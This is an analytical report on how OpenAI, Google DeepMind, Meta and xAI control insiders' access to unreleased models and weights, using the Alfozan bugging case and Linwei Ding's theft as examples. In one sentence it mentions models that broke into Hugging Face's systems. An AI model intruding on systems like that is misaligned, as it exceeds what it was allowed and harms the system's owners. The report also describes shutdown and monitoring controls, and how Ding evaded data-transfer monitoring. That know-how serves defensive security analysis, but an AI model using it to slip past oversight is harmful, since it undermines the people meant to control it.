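OpenAI had learned in the summer why staff access to an unreleased model needs a separate check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

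OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a general procedure with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, which suggests that it doesn't check all of them. OpenAI's account does not identify who conducts the ordinary review or whether an executive can overrule it.

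During research, a model runs in an isolated environment. After the review, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI monitors all such use, looking especially for data leaving the company or going to unapproved recipients. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, must by default work with a feature that assesses potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

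Models at this stage run with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public gets, which is the most important detail for insider misuse. An ordinary employee who asks for help with either should therefore get the same refusals as a customer. Few developers' statements about internal use are this specific, and this one addresses the kind of access that Anthropic's contractors had, to a model without its filters.

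The account is less clear about the research stage, because it does not say whether the public filters also run then. OpenAI says it isolates research models partly because they have not yet had the safety training and reviews required for release. It relies on three layers of isolation, on monitoring every frontier model's output, and on a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room acts in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher leaves a stop function out of her own program. These measures are strong for containing a model, but they were not designed for a researcher who asks a half-trained model a dangerous question and reads the answer.

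## Incidents and press reports on access inside OpenAI

OpenAI chose to disclose AccessManager and the commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework. Prosecutors, reporters and former employees have disclosed other information. Much of it comes from anonymous sources or is disputed, and most of it concerns code, documents and conversations rather than model weights.

The most detailed account comes from a criminal case. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer OpenAI has since fired, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in September 2026. He is presumed innocent, and one of his lawyers told the BBC that the allegations seemed "wholly out of character", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

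### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) adds details from an FBI agent's affidavit, which relies mainly on camera footage and computer logs.

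| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors allege, or what happened in court |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks an internal OpenAI tool about meeting rooms and who uses them |
| September | Office cameras record him near the executive conference room on ten different days |
| 24 to 30 September | An account linked to his wife asks a chatbot how to build, test and hide a recorder |
| 28 September | The recorder goes into a USB port behind the room's television, wrapped in toilet paper |
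| 30 September | OpenAI staff find it |
| 5 October | A hidden camera films him looking behind the television; security staff find a similar device in a bag he left elsewhere |
| 9 October | Federal agents arrest him |
| 19 October | A magistrate judge orders him held without bail |
| 24 November | The same judge allows his release on a $1 million bond |
| 25 November | Prosecutors ask the court to revoke his release |

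The internal tool is an AI agent that helps OpenAI's staff find company information. Alfozan allegedly asked it which rooms held six or more people, where outside partners usually met and what meetings a particular room had that day.

Prosecutors allege that a chatbot, which they have not named, provided the instructions for building the recorder. The complaint does not charge Alfozan's wife, and prosecutors say the account linked to her shared identifiers with his own. Prompts from the account linked to her allegedly included the unique network address of the recorder that staff later found. If so, they closely connect the account to the device but are weaker evidence of who typed them.

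Nobody has shown that the recorder captured a conversation. OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card, but according to the FBI agent, nobody could recover or decrypt the files.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, for using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison. It does not require prosecutors to prove that he stole any technology, although the US Attorney in San Francisco described the arrest as part of an effort to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology".

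The dispute over bail for Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, has mostly been about his ties to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia.

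Alfozan's lawyers later argued that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government when he granted bail, The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports.

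Prosecutors want to revoke the release of the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, and they still consider him likely to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. His lawyer says he has complied with the conditions of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The bail ruling will reveal little about OpenAI's controls.

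### What the allegations reveal about OpenAI's controls

If the allegations are true, they are mainly evidence about physical security. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it, but he still got in with a recorder. OpenAI had no camera there at the time. His alleged return on 5 October is weaker evidence of a security failure, because OpenAI had installed a hidden camera by then and presumably wanted to see who came back.

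Staff found the recorder after about two days, which seems quick for a thumb-sized device. The Justice Department credits "OpenAI personnel" with the discovery, but they could have found it in a routine search or by chance. A routine search would be more reassuring, since OpenAI could expect it to work again.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and which employee had planted it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Federal agents made the arrest only nine days after the discovery, but the investigators had a physical object to start from and could search the company's records for anything connected to it.

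Routine monitoring has to detect a problem without that help, and there is less evidence that it worked here. Alfozan allegedly asked the internal tool his first question 44 days before staff found the recorder. Prosecutors can quote his questions, so somebody kept a record of them, but no public evidence shows that they raised an alert at the time. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about the questions before the recorder was found and had received no answer by publication.

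A useful alert would have been hard to design, because employees often ask where meeting rooms are. One alleged search was more unusual. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. That search might be normal for someone working on a Saudi deal, but it looks stranger from an engineer on the product team who had also been asking where executives meet. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it looks for unusual internal activity, which in a case like this would mean comparing an employee's searches with their job and with each other.

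The case does not test OpenAI's controls on access to model weights. The charge does not concern weights, and if Alfozan never tried to open the storage that holds them, he never triggered the approval rules for it. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company said this while the FBI was still investigating, and the word "inappropriately" leaves open whether he read code that his job allowed him to read.

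A recorder can capture information that those rules do not protect. People used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans, and to hold briefings with government officials. An eavesdropper could learn what had worked for OpenAI without copying a model. Limits on outgoing data would not help much either, because an hour of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second takes about 7 megabytes, and someone could carry the memory card out of the building.

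Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) see the case as a reason for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Such controls might have made it harder to find out where executives meet, but they wouldn't have kept out an employee who already knew.

### Code and documents that many staff could read

Some OpenAI employees were worried about internal access long before anyone found the recorder. AsiaOne reports that five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

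The most concrete complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo), so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and in the messaging app Slack, where some employees feared a determined intruder could find crucial information.

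OpenAI's 2024 post required approval to merge code, not to read it, and promised least privilege for computing clusters. The sources' account does not contradict that, but if they are right, OpenAI did not apply least privilege to reading its code.

The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material. The internal tool in the Alfozan case raises a similar problem. An employee with permission to see thousands of documents would never have had time to read them all, so much of that permission went unused. With an AI agent, the same employee can ask a question and get an answer drawn from any of them, which makes broad permissions riskier even where nobody has changed them.

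OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

Both accounts could be true. The phrase "much of" its most sensitive work allows for exceptions, and employees may disagree with the company about which details are critical. Keeping the weights elsewhere is consistent with the 2024 post. Someone who copied only the code would still have to pay to train a model, but might learn a good deal about how to do it. The sources are anonymous and some of their complaints concern past practice, so it's hard to know how open the repository still was when Reuters published its report in November 2026.

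Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. One of them said that in August, more than a month before the alleged bugging, Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. He may have done so because of the models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, since OpenAI also announced its response to that incident in August.

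OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, was more critical, writing that AI leaders competing this hard "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

### The 2023 forum intrusion and the Aschenbrenner memo

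In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details from their conversations. The breach became public more than a year later, when the New York Times published *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024). The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

Executives told the staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but they did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Although the intruder was an outsider, the incident bears on internal access because someone who breaks into a forum can see what its members see. A break-in can therefore expose more when staff share more there.

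Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI, sent board members a memo he wrote arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, alleging a leak, but the two sides disagree about why he was fired.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. He said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. OpenAI told the Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. It also said it had dealt with the forum intrusion before he joined. An outsider would need to see the memo, the document and OpenAI's internal correspondence to decide who is right.

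By 2025 OpenAI was restricting information more tightly, according to the Financial Times article *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (2025). While OpenAI was developing the reasoning model o1, employees had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing the work in a shared office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept some technology on offline computers, used fingerprint checks for some areas and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

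These tents could explain why both sides of the later Reuters report sound plausible, since OpenAI could close off its most secret projects while leaving most of its ordinary code open to engineers. If the allegations against Alfozan are true, the fingerprint checks either did not cover the conference room or did not keep him out.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Stricter rules on information can also discourage employees from telling outsiders about risks. On 9 October 2026, the day agents arrested Alfozan, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny points out that CNBC mentioned the dismissals in its coverage of the bugging case but did not connect the two.

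OpenAI fired three safety researchers and called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

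OpenAI has a reasonable argument for applying its rules to safety researchers. If employees could ignore the rules whenever they believed disclosure would make AI safer, a spy could claim to believe the same thing. A recruiter could also exploit that belief in an honest employee, as RAND warned. Even when the recipient is trustworthy, a company may want to control which details employees share and how the recipient protects them.

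The researchers' concern is also serious. An evaluator such as METR needs employees who will explain what a company's documents leave out and raise problems nobody has asked about. If staff have to clear every such conversation with management, the company can influence what the evaluator finds. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. This could happen even if all three did break a rule, because colleagues who don't know exactly what was prohibited may say less.

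Whether the dismissals were fair depends largely on what the researchers shared, what the policies allowed and whether OpenAI had enforced them the same way before. A company could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with its evaluator in advance on what staff may discuss without asking permission. Researchers could then speak freely within those limits, and management would have clearer grounds for acting against anyone who exceeded them.

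The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 protect certain employees who report catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. METR, OpenAI's evaluator, is a private organisation and falls into none of these groups. An OpenAI researcher may therefore have stronger legal protection when taking a concern to the state than when taking it to METR.

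## Google DeepMind's security levels and the insider threat

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described the steps an employee goes through to reach model weights. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, instead lists dangerous capabilities in its main safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, and recommends a level of security for any model that has them. Readers have to infer from a level's definition how it would affect an engineer who wants to copy Gemini, and Google DeepMind has changed those definitions several times since 2024.

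### Version 1.0 and its ladder of access

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, had its own scale for protecting weights:

- **Level 0** is ordinary corporate security, such as multi-factor authentication and basic access control.
- **Level 1** limits access to the raw files of the most valuable models, separates models in development from those in production, and keeps a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge.
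- **Level 2** changes the company's tools so that nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw files alone, except where there is a business need.
- **Level 3** allows access only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging.
- **Level 4** puts the weights out of reach of people in general, even several people acting together, and runs the most valuable models on dedicated hardware that protects data during computation.

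Level 2 is the first that would clearly hinder a lone insider, but members of the core research team, who know the models best, could still open the weights without anyone's approval. Level 3 would make them use a special workstation, which would help against a hacker who has taken over an account. It would also leave a better record of a theft. But only level 4 would end unilateral access. The description of level 3 still refers to "developers with unilateral access to raw models", so Google DeepMind evidently expected some people to keep it at that level.

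Google DeepMind did not disclose which security level its models had reached. It listed measures that "may be applied" but left matching them to particular capabilities for a later version of the framework. It aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025. The levels were therefore options that committed the company to very little, but no later version has been as specific about who could reach the weights and from where.

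The first version also considered employees who misuse a model without copying it. For models that needed stronger safeguards, Google DeepMind suggested "some protection against inappropriate internal access", such as automatic monitoring and logging of large-scale internal use. For the most dangerous capabilities it suggested "highly restricted and monitored internal use".

### RAND's levels replace the ladder

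Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, replaced the first version's scale with RAND's security levels. It also matched those levels to capability thresholds, a step the first version had put off. Each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, marks the point at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm.

| What the model can do | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
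|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Help with severe cyberattacks | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Manipulate people on a large scale | Not covered | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI research | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Fully automate AI research | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Google DeepMind adopted RAND's principles, which identify the attackers that each level should stop, but not its benchmarks, which are the concrete measures that RAND lists for each level. The benchmarks contain the details that matter most for the insider threat, such as the cap on how many people may copy the weights and the approvals that each copy needs. Google DeepMind can therefore claim to be aligned with a level while using quite different controls. It has a fair reason for this, since RAND warns that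 the benchmarks are not a standard and that the right measures will change. However, outsiders can't use RAND's list to infer what Google does.

The choice of level 2 mattered more for insider threats, which RAND explicitly excludes from that level. For more than 14 months, the security that Google DeepMind recommended for a model able to help build a biological weapon was not meant to stop an employee from stealing it. The company argued that the people such a model would help most have few resources and so are unlikely to be capable thieves. That is plausible for outsiders, but an insider needs little money or skill. The argument therefore doesn't cover a poorly funded extremist who gets a job at Google or befriends an employee.

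Google DeepMind estimated in 2024 that even level 1 of its old security scale was roughly equivalent to RAND's third level. The company had not tied the old levels to any capability, so version 2.0 is not a retreat from a commitment.

### Recommendations for the whole industry

Each level is Google DeepMind's view of the minimum security that the whole field should apply, rather than a simple promise about Gemini. In version 2.0, the company called some of its safeguards "recommendations for the industry collectively" and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It says its security "may commonly exceed" the minimums in practice, which is neither a commitment nor a measurement.

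Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, removed the warning about other developers and added a list of ways in which a model could be acceptable. The weights can have the recommended level of security, or Google DeepMind can judge that the existing security is adequate or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Existing security could be adequate, for example, because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore justify protecting a model poorly if competitors did the same with a comparable one.

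Its justification is that strong security at one company does little for society if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. This argument applies better to foreign intelligence services than to insiders. An intelligence service can choose the easiest target among several companies, so strong security at one may only divert it to another. A disgruntled engineer at Google has access only to Google's models, so tighter access rules there would prevent that theft whatever other developers do.

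Version 3.0 also gave slightly more detail on the levels, in footnotes listing what each "may include". Level 2 may include access management, secure storage and detection of suspicious activity. Level 3 may add measures "designed to prevent unilateral access" and protection against data leaving the company. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and better data-centre security.

Two-party control is meant to prevent "unilateral access", in which one person can act alone. Google DeepMind mentions unilateral access only for a model that has already sped up AI research substantially. A model that can greatly assist cyberattacks needs only level 2, and the footnote to that level does not mention a second approver.

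### What Security Level 2+ adds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, brought insiders into the lower level. "Security Level 2+" starts from RAND's second level and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. They "may include, for example":

- dedicated insider-risk teams
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
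- review of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

The first two items are aimed most directly at employees. Reviewing training data could also reveal an insider who tries to change how a model behaves without touching the finished weights. The simulated attacks might be a good test of insider controls if the testers start with an employee's credentials, but Google DeepMind says only that the attacks imitate well-resourced adversaries. Several items resemble measures in the EU Code of Practice, which Google has signed, so Google DeepMind may have listed them as much because of the Code as because of any change in how Google works.

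None of the six examples is mandatory, and none requires a second person's approval. Preventing unilateral access is still an example for level 3. A single engineer could therefore open the weights of a model that had reached the cyberattack threshold, and Google DeepMind could still describe its security as level 2+. Its aim covers insiders, with no exception for those with the most access, but it does not commit to two-party control, the measure most likely to stop them. Anthropic describes two-party control in detail but excludes the employees who go through it from its security standard.

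The new version widens the goal from preventing theft of weights to also preventing their "unauthorized modification", which California's SB 53 also covers. Its requirements are weaker for employees who use a model without stealing or modifying it. Google DeepMind writes that the risk of insiders misusing a model with these capabilities is "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions, and that nothing further is required for now. It requires safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring and detection of jailbreaks, only before releases outside the company.

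When a model reaches the thresholds for AI research, Google DeepMind's framework requires a review of "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. An employee who privately asks an unfiltered model for help with a cyberattack would not obviously trigger that review. OpenAI, by contrast, has said its staff get the same filters as the public once a model moves from research to internal use.

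Google DeepMind gives no evidence for its confidence in the baseline controls. A background check covers a person's past, so it is little help against an employee whose loyalties or finances change after hiring. Access restrictions might be a strong safeguard if very few people could use an unfiltered model, but the framework includes no figure for how many can.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes level 2+ as an improvement but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. The governance section is a single paragraph, which says that the company has clearly assigned responsibilities but does not identify who decides whether the security of a model's weights is adequate.

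### Has Google said that a model meets a level?

Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. It is the last entry on Google DeepMind's list of versions. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for significant but less than severe harm, and the company still used them in a report published six months later.

Google DeepMind's reports on individual models mostly assess whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, which determines what security the framework recommends. They don't establish that the weights have that security. According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by ConductAtlas, the model passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level, at which the framework would call for stronger weight security. Google DeepMind added that it continued "to deploy mitigations in this domain", which could mean filters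 for customers, controls on staff or both.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter called "Safety and Security Mitigations". Its headings cover training, safeguards while the model is in use, enforcement against customers' accounts, control of the AI itself and a programme for trusted users, but none is devoted to weight security or insiders. Another heading gives the finding that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". If that is correct, the model is probably below the threshold at which the framework recommends level 3, which includes measures against unilateral access.

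The company has described some of its existing practices. When it published version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it continued to apply security measures before models reach critical thresholds, as part of normal development. Neither statement identifies a security level that Gemini's weights have met, and neither do any of the framework's four versions.

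### Google's company-wide controls

Google has protected email, search histories and customers' files for far longer than it has protected frontier models, so its general security may be stronger than the framework suggests. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind writes that it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" through the Secure AI Framework, Google's general scheme for securing AI systems, and the company's common infrastructure. The scheme's principles, such as "strong security foundations" and "automated defenses", give little information about access to weights, but Google's documentation of the infrastructure is more useful.

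One control, Binary Authorization for Borg, is explicitly meant to reduce insider risk. Borg is the system that runs programs across Google's data centres. Before a program starts on Borg, the control automatically checks where it came from. In the strictest setup, an approved system must have built the program from source code that a second engineer has reviewed. This stops an engineer from running an unreviewed program under the identity of a trusted service and using that service's permissions to read private data.

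The same check could protect weights. Suppose only one service can read Gemini's weight files. An engineer could try to steal them by changing that service to send copies elsewhere, but a colleague would have to approve the change, and the check would reject any unreviewed version. However, a service's owners can set the check to log violations without blocking them, and engineers can override it in an emergency, which leaves a record. The check also does little to stop someone who has permission to open the files directly, as some researchers were expected to have under version 1.0 of the framework.

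Multi-party authorization, Google's version of two-party control, would address that case. Google engineers described it in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book on the company's methods. Google's infrastructure overview also mentions two-party approval for some administrative actions. So Google had both the idea and the software years before Anthropic recommended two-party control to the AI industry.

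The Frontier Safety Framework does not mention either control by name or state that either applies to Gemini's weights. Google came closest to making that connection in its 2023 reply to the British government, in which Google DeepMind wrote that its models are developed, trained and stored within Google's infrastructure, and that the team monitoring this infrastructure around the clock includes a group for insider threats. It is reasonable to infer that some of the general controls cover the weights. It is much less clear whether the stricter ones do, because researchers constantly need to run new, unreviewed code, and a rule designed for a finished service like Gmail would be hard to impose on an experiment.

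### Linwei Ding and the limits of Google's monitoring

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is a rare example of how Google's general controls worked against a real insider. Ding took files about the hardware and software used to train and run models, but no model weights. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems built on other companies' graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. The theft ended before Google published its framework, so the case is evidence about the infrastructure the framework relies on, not about the framework itself.

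Google hired Ding in 2019. According to the indictment, the case unfolded as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| June 2022 | A Chinese technology company offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and helps the company raise money |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
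| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own AI company in China and is its chief executive |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account, while in China |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about that upload |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has presented his company to investors in Beijing |
| 6 March 2024 | Federal agents arrest him in California |

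Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google had software that monitored certain transfers out of its network, but the PDFs no longer looked like the original files, which prosecutors said helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

The building's entry controls also failed to reveal Ding's absence. In December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States, which made it look as though he was working there while he was in China. Comparing the badge scans with the location of his network connections might have exposed this.

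Google's monitoring detected Ding's upload on 2 December, and an investigator spoke to him within a week. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google apparently accepted this, because it found the earlier uploads only after it learned, three weeks later, of his presentation in Beijing. It then cut off his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched the history of his network activity. By then, more than 19 months had passed since the first upload.

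The logs had preserved the evidence, but Google did not search them early enough. A search of his history on 8 December, when Google already knew that he had sent confidential files to a personal account, would presumably have found the rest. Google had promised the White House five months earlier that it would detect insider threats. That promise covered only unreleased weights, not these files, but the delay suggests that Google was slow to follow up a warning.

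Weights would have been harder to steal this way, because nobody can paste terabytes of numbers into a notes application and an upload of that size should stand out far more than a few PDFs. But the controls Google has described for software would have done little to stop Ding, because he could already read the documents and did not need to run an unreviewed program in a data centre. Level 2+ might not have stopped him either. A background check in 2019 could not have revealed a job offer made in 2022, although a dedicated insider-risk team might have connected the uploads, the long stay in China and the outside company.

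In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10. His lawyer had argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google let thousands of employees see them. US law treats information as a trade secret only if the company takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so the verdict implies that Google's measures were reasonable, even though they did not stop Ding. That standard is much lower than being able to stop a determined employee.

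## What Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described some of their access controls in detail. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have mostly published only a few lines in their safety frameworks, although Amazon attached a three-page appendix on its general security. All four companies name insiders as a threat, but none of their frameworks requires a second person to approve access to model weights.

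### Meta's open and closed models

Meta releases the weights of some models and keeps others closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (October 2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that anyone can download. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.6 terabytes. Before the release made theft pointless, an employee who wanted to leak the weights would have had to get that much data out of Meta unnoticed.

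Meta still needs insider controls for a model it plans to give away. It decides whether to publish the weights only after testing what the model can do, and an employee who leaked them early would make that decision for the company. Tampering is also more serious than with a closed model. If an engineer hid a flaw in the weights shortly before release, everyone who downloaded them would get the flaw. Meta could publish corrected weights but could not repair the copies people had already downloaded.

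Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on Mac Studios, Apple's desktop computers, so someone who stole a closed model of similar size and design would not need a data centre to run it.

How much a stolen model is worth depends on what people can already download. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Lambert wrote that without it and one other new release, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. A thief would gain little from a closed Meta model that was weaker than these open models.

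The rules for Meta's stronger closed models are in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose current version dates from 7 April 2026. Meta rates each model before adding safeguards. A model is high risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of biological weapons. One way for a model to reach the critical level is for continued development alone to carry that danger. The rating determines how Meta secures the weights:

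- For a **moderate or lower** rating, security depends on how Meta plans to release the model.
- For a **high** rating, Meta starts "protocols for heightened access controls to model weights" and adds protection against theft and tampering.
- For a **critical** rating, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees those protocols, which apply "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

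The last condition is in the wrong place. As written, the framework lets Meta cite cost as a reason for weaker access controls on its most dangerous models, but not on merely high-risk ones. This may be careless drafting. It also does not define "heightened", so outsiders can't tell whether the word means a second approval, a shorter list of people with access or something else.

Meta is unusually frank about why strict access limits are hard to apply to critical models. It calls them "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developers need "broader team interaction with the model". Meta evidently agrees with the RAND experts who thought deep cuts in access were unworkable. It promises to continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk, but it does not explain which safeguard would protect against its own staff in place of strict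 access limits.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) rated the first Muse Spark model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) also could not rule out a high rating for cyberattacks. Meta's framework therefore required heightened access controls on both models before release.

Meta does not mention those controls in the July report's one paragraph on security. It calls its strategy "multi-pronged" and "lifecycle-driven", and says the pillars are the same as in April. Only the April report explains what those pillars are, so a detail missing from Meta's framework may still appear in another of its publications. In the framework, Meta promises a "baseline of controls" against theft and tampering by "internal and external threat actors". That wording includes insiders and, unlike Anthropic's,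 does not exclude those with the most access.

Meta says more about its staff's use of models than the other three companies do. It regularly assesses whether internal use could cause a catastrophe and, "as appropriate", sends the authorities a summary. Meta expects to need new systems to analyse how people inside the company use its models, but its framework presents these as future work. Its main concern there is a model escaping human control rather than an employee misusing one.

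Meta keeps a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that has never had refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Testers need this version to measure what the model can do at worst. An insider planning a cyberattack would also want it, and the framework has no rule on who may use it.

Meta was still developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished. All reports would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who are also in charge of heightened access controls. Unless Meta adds an exception, a report that one of them had bypassed those controls would also reach that person.

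### xAI and the instructions behind Grok

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX, has updated its framework quickly as new rules arrived. The version from xAI (2025), last updated two days before California's SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with that law. The next version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission could start issuing fines. It borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter xAI has signed.

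Following the Code, xAI promises to keep a documented Security Goal that identifies the attackers it defends against, including "insider threats" and "state-sponsored actors". Taken literally, this is more ambitious than Anthropic's standard, which excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. But xAI says only that it designs its measures with these attackers in mind, and doesn't claim the measures would stop them.

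xAI describes its security measures only briefly. It encrypts weights, grants access by role and monitors in real time "to prevent unauthorized transfer". It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and supports this with SOC 2 Type II evaluations. It does not say whether those evaluations cover the systems where researchers work with unreleased weights.

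xAI also mentions least privilege and regular reviews of access, but in a paragraph about protecting personal data and users' content. The same rules may apply to weights. A company that wanted to make that clear could have done so in a few words.

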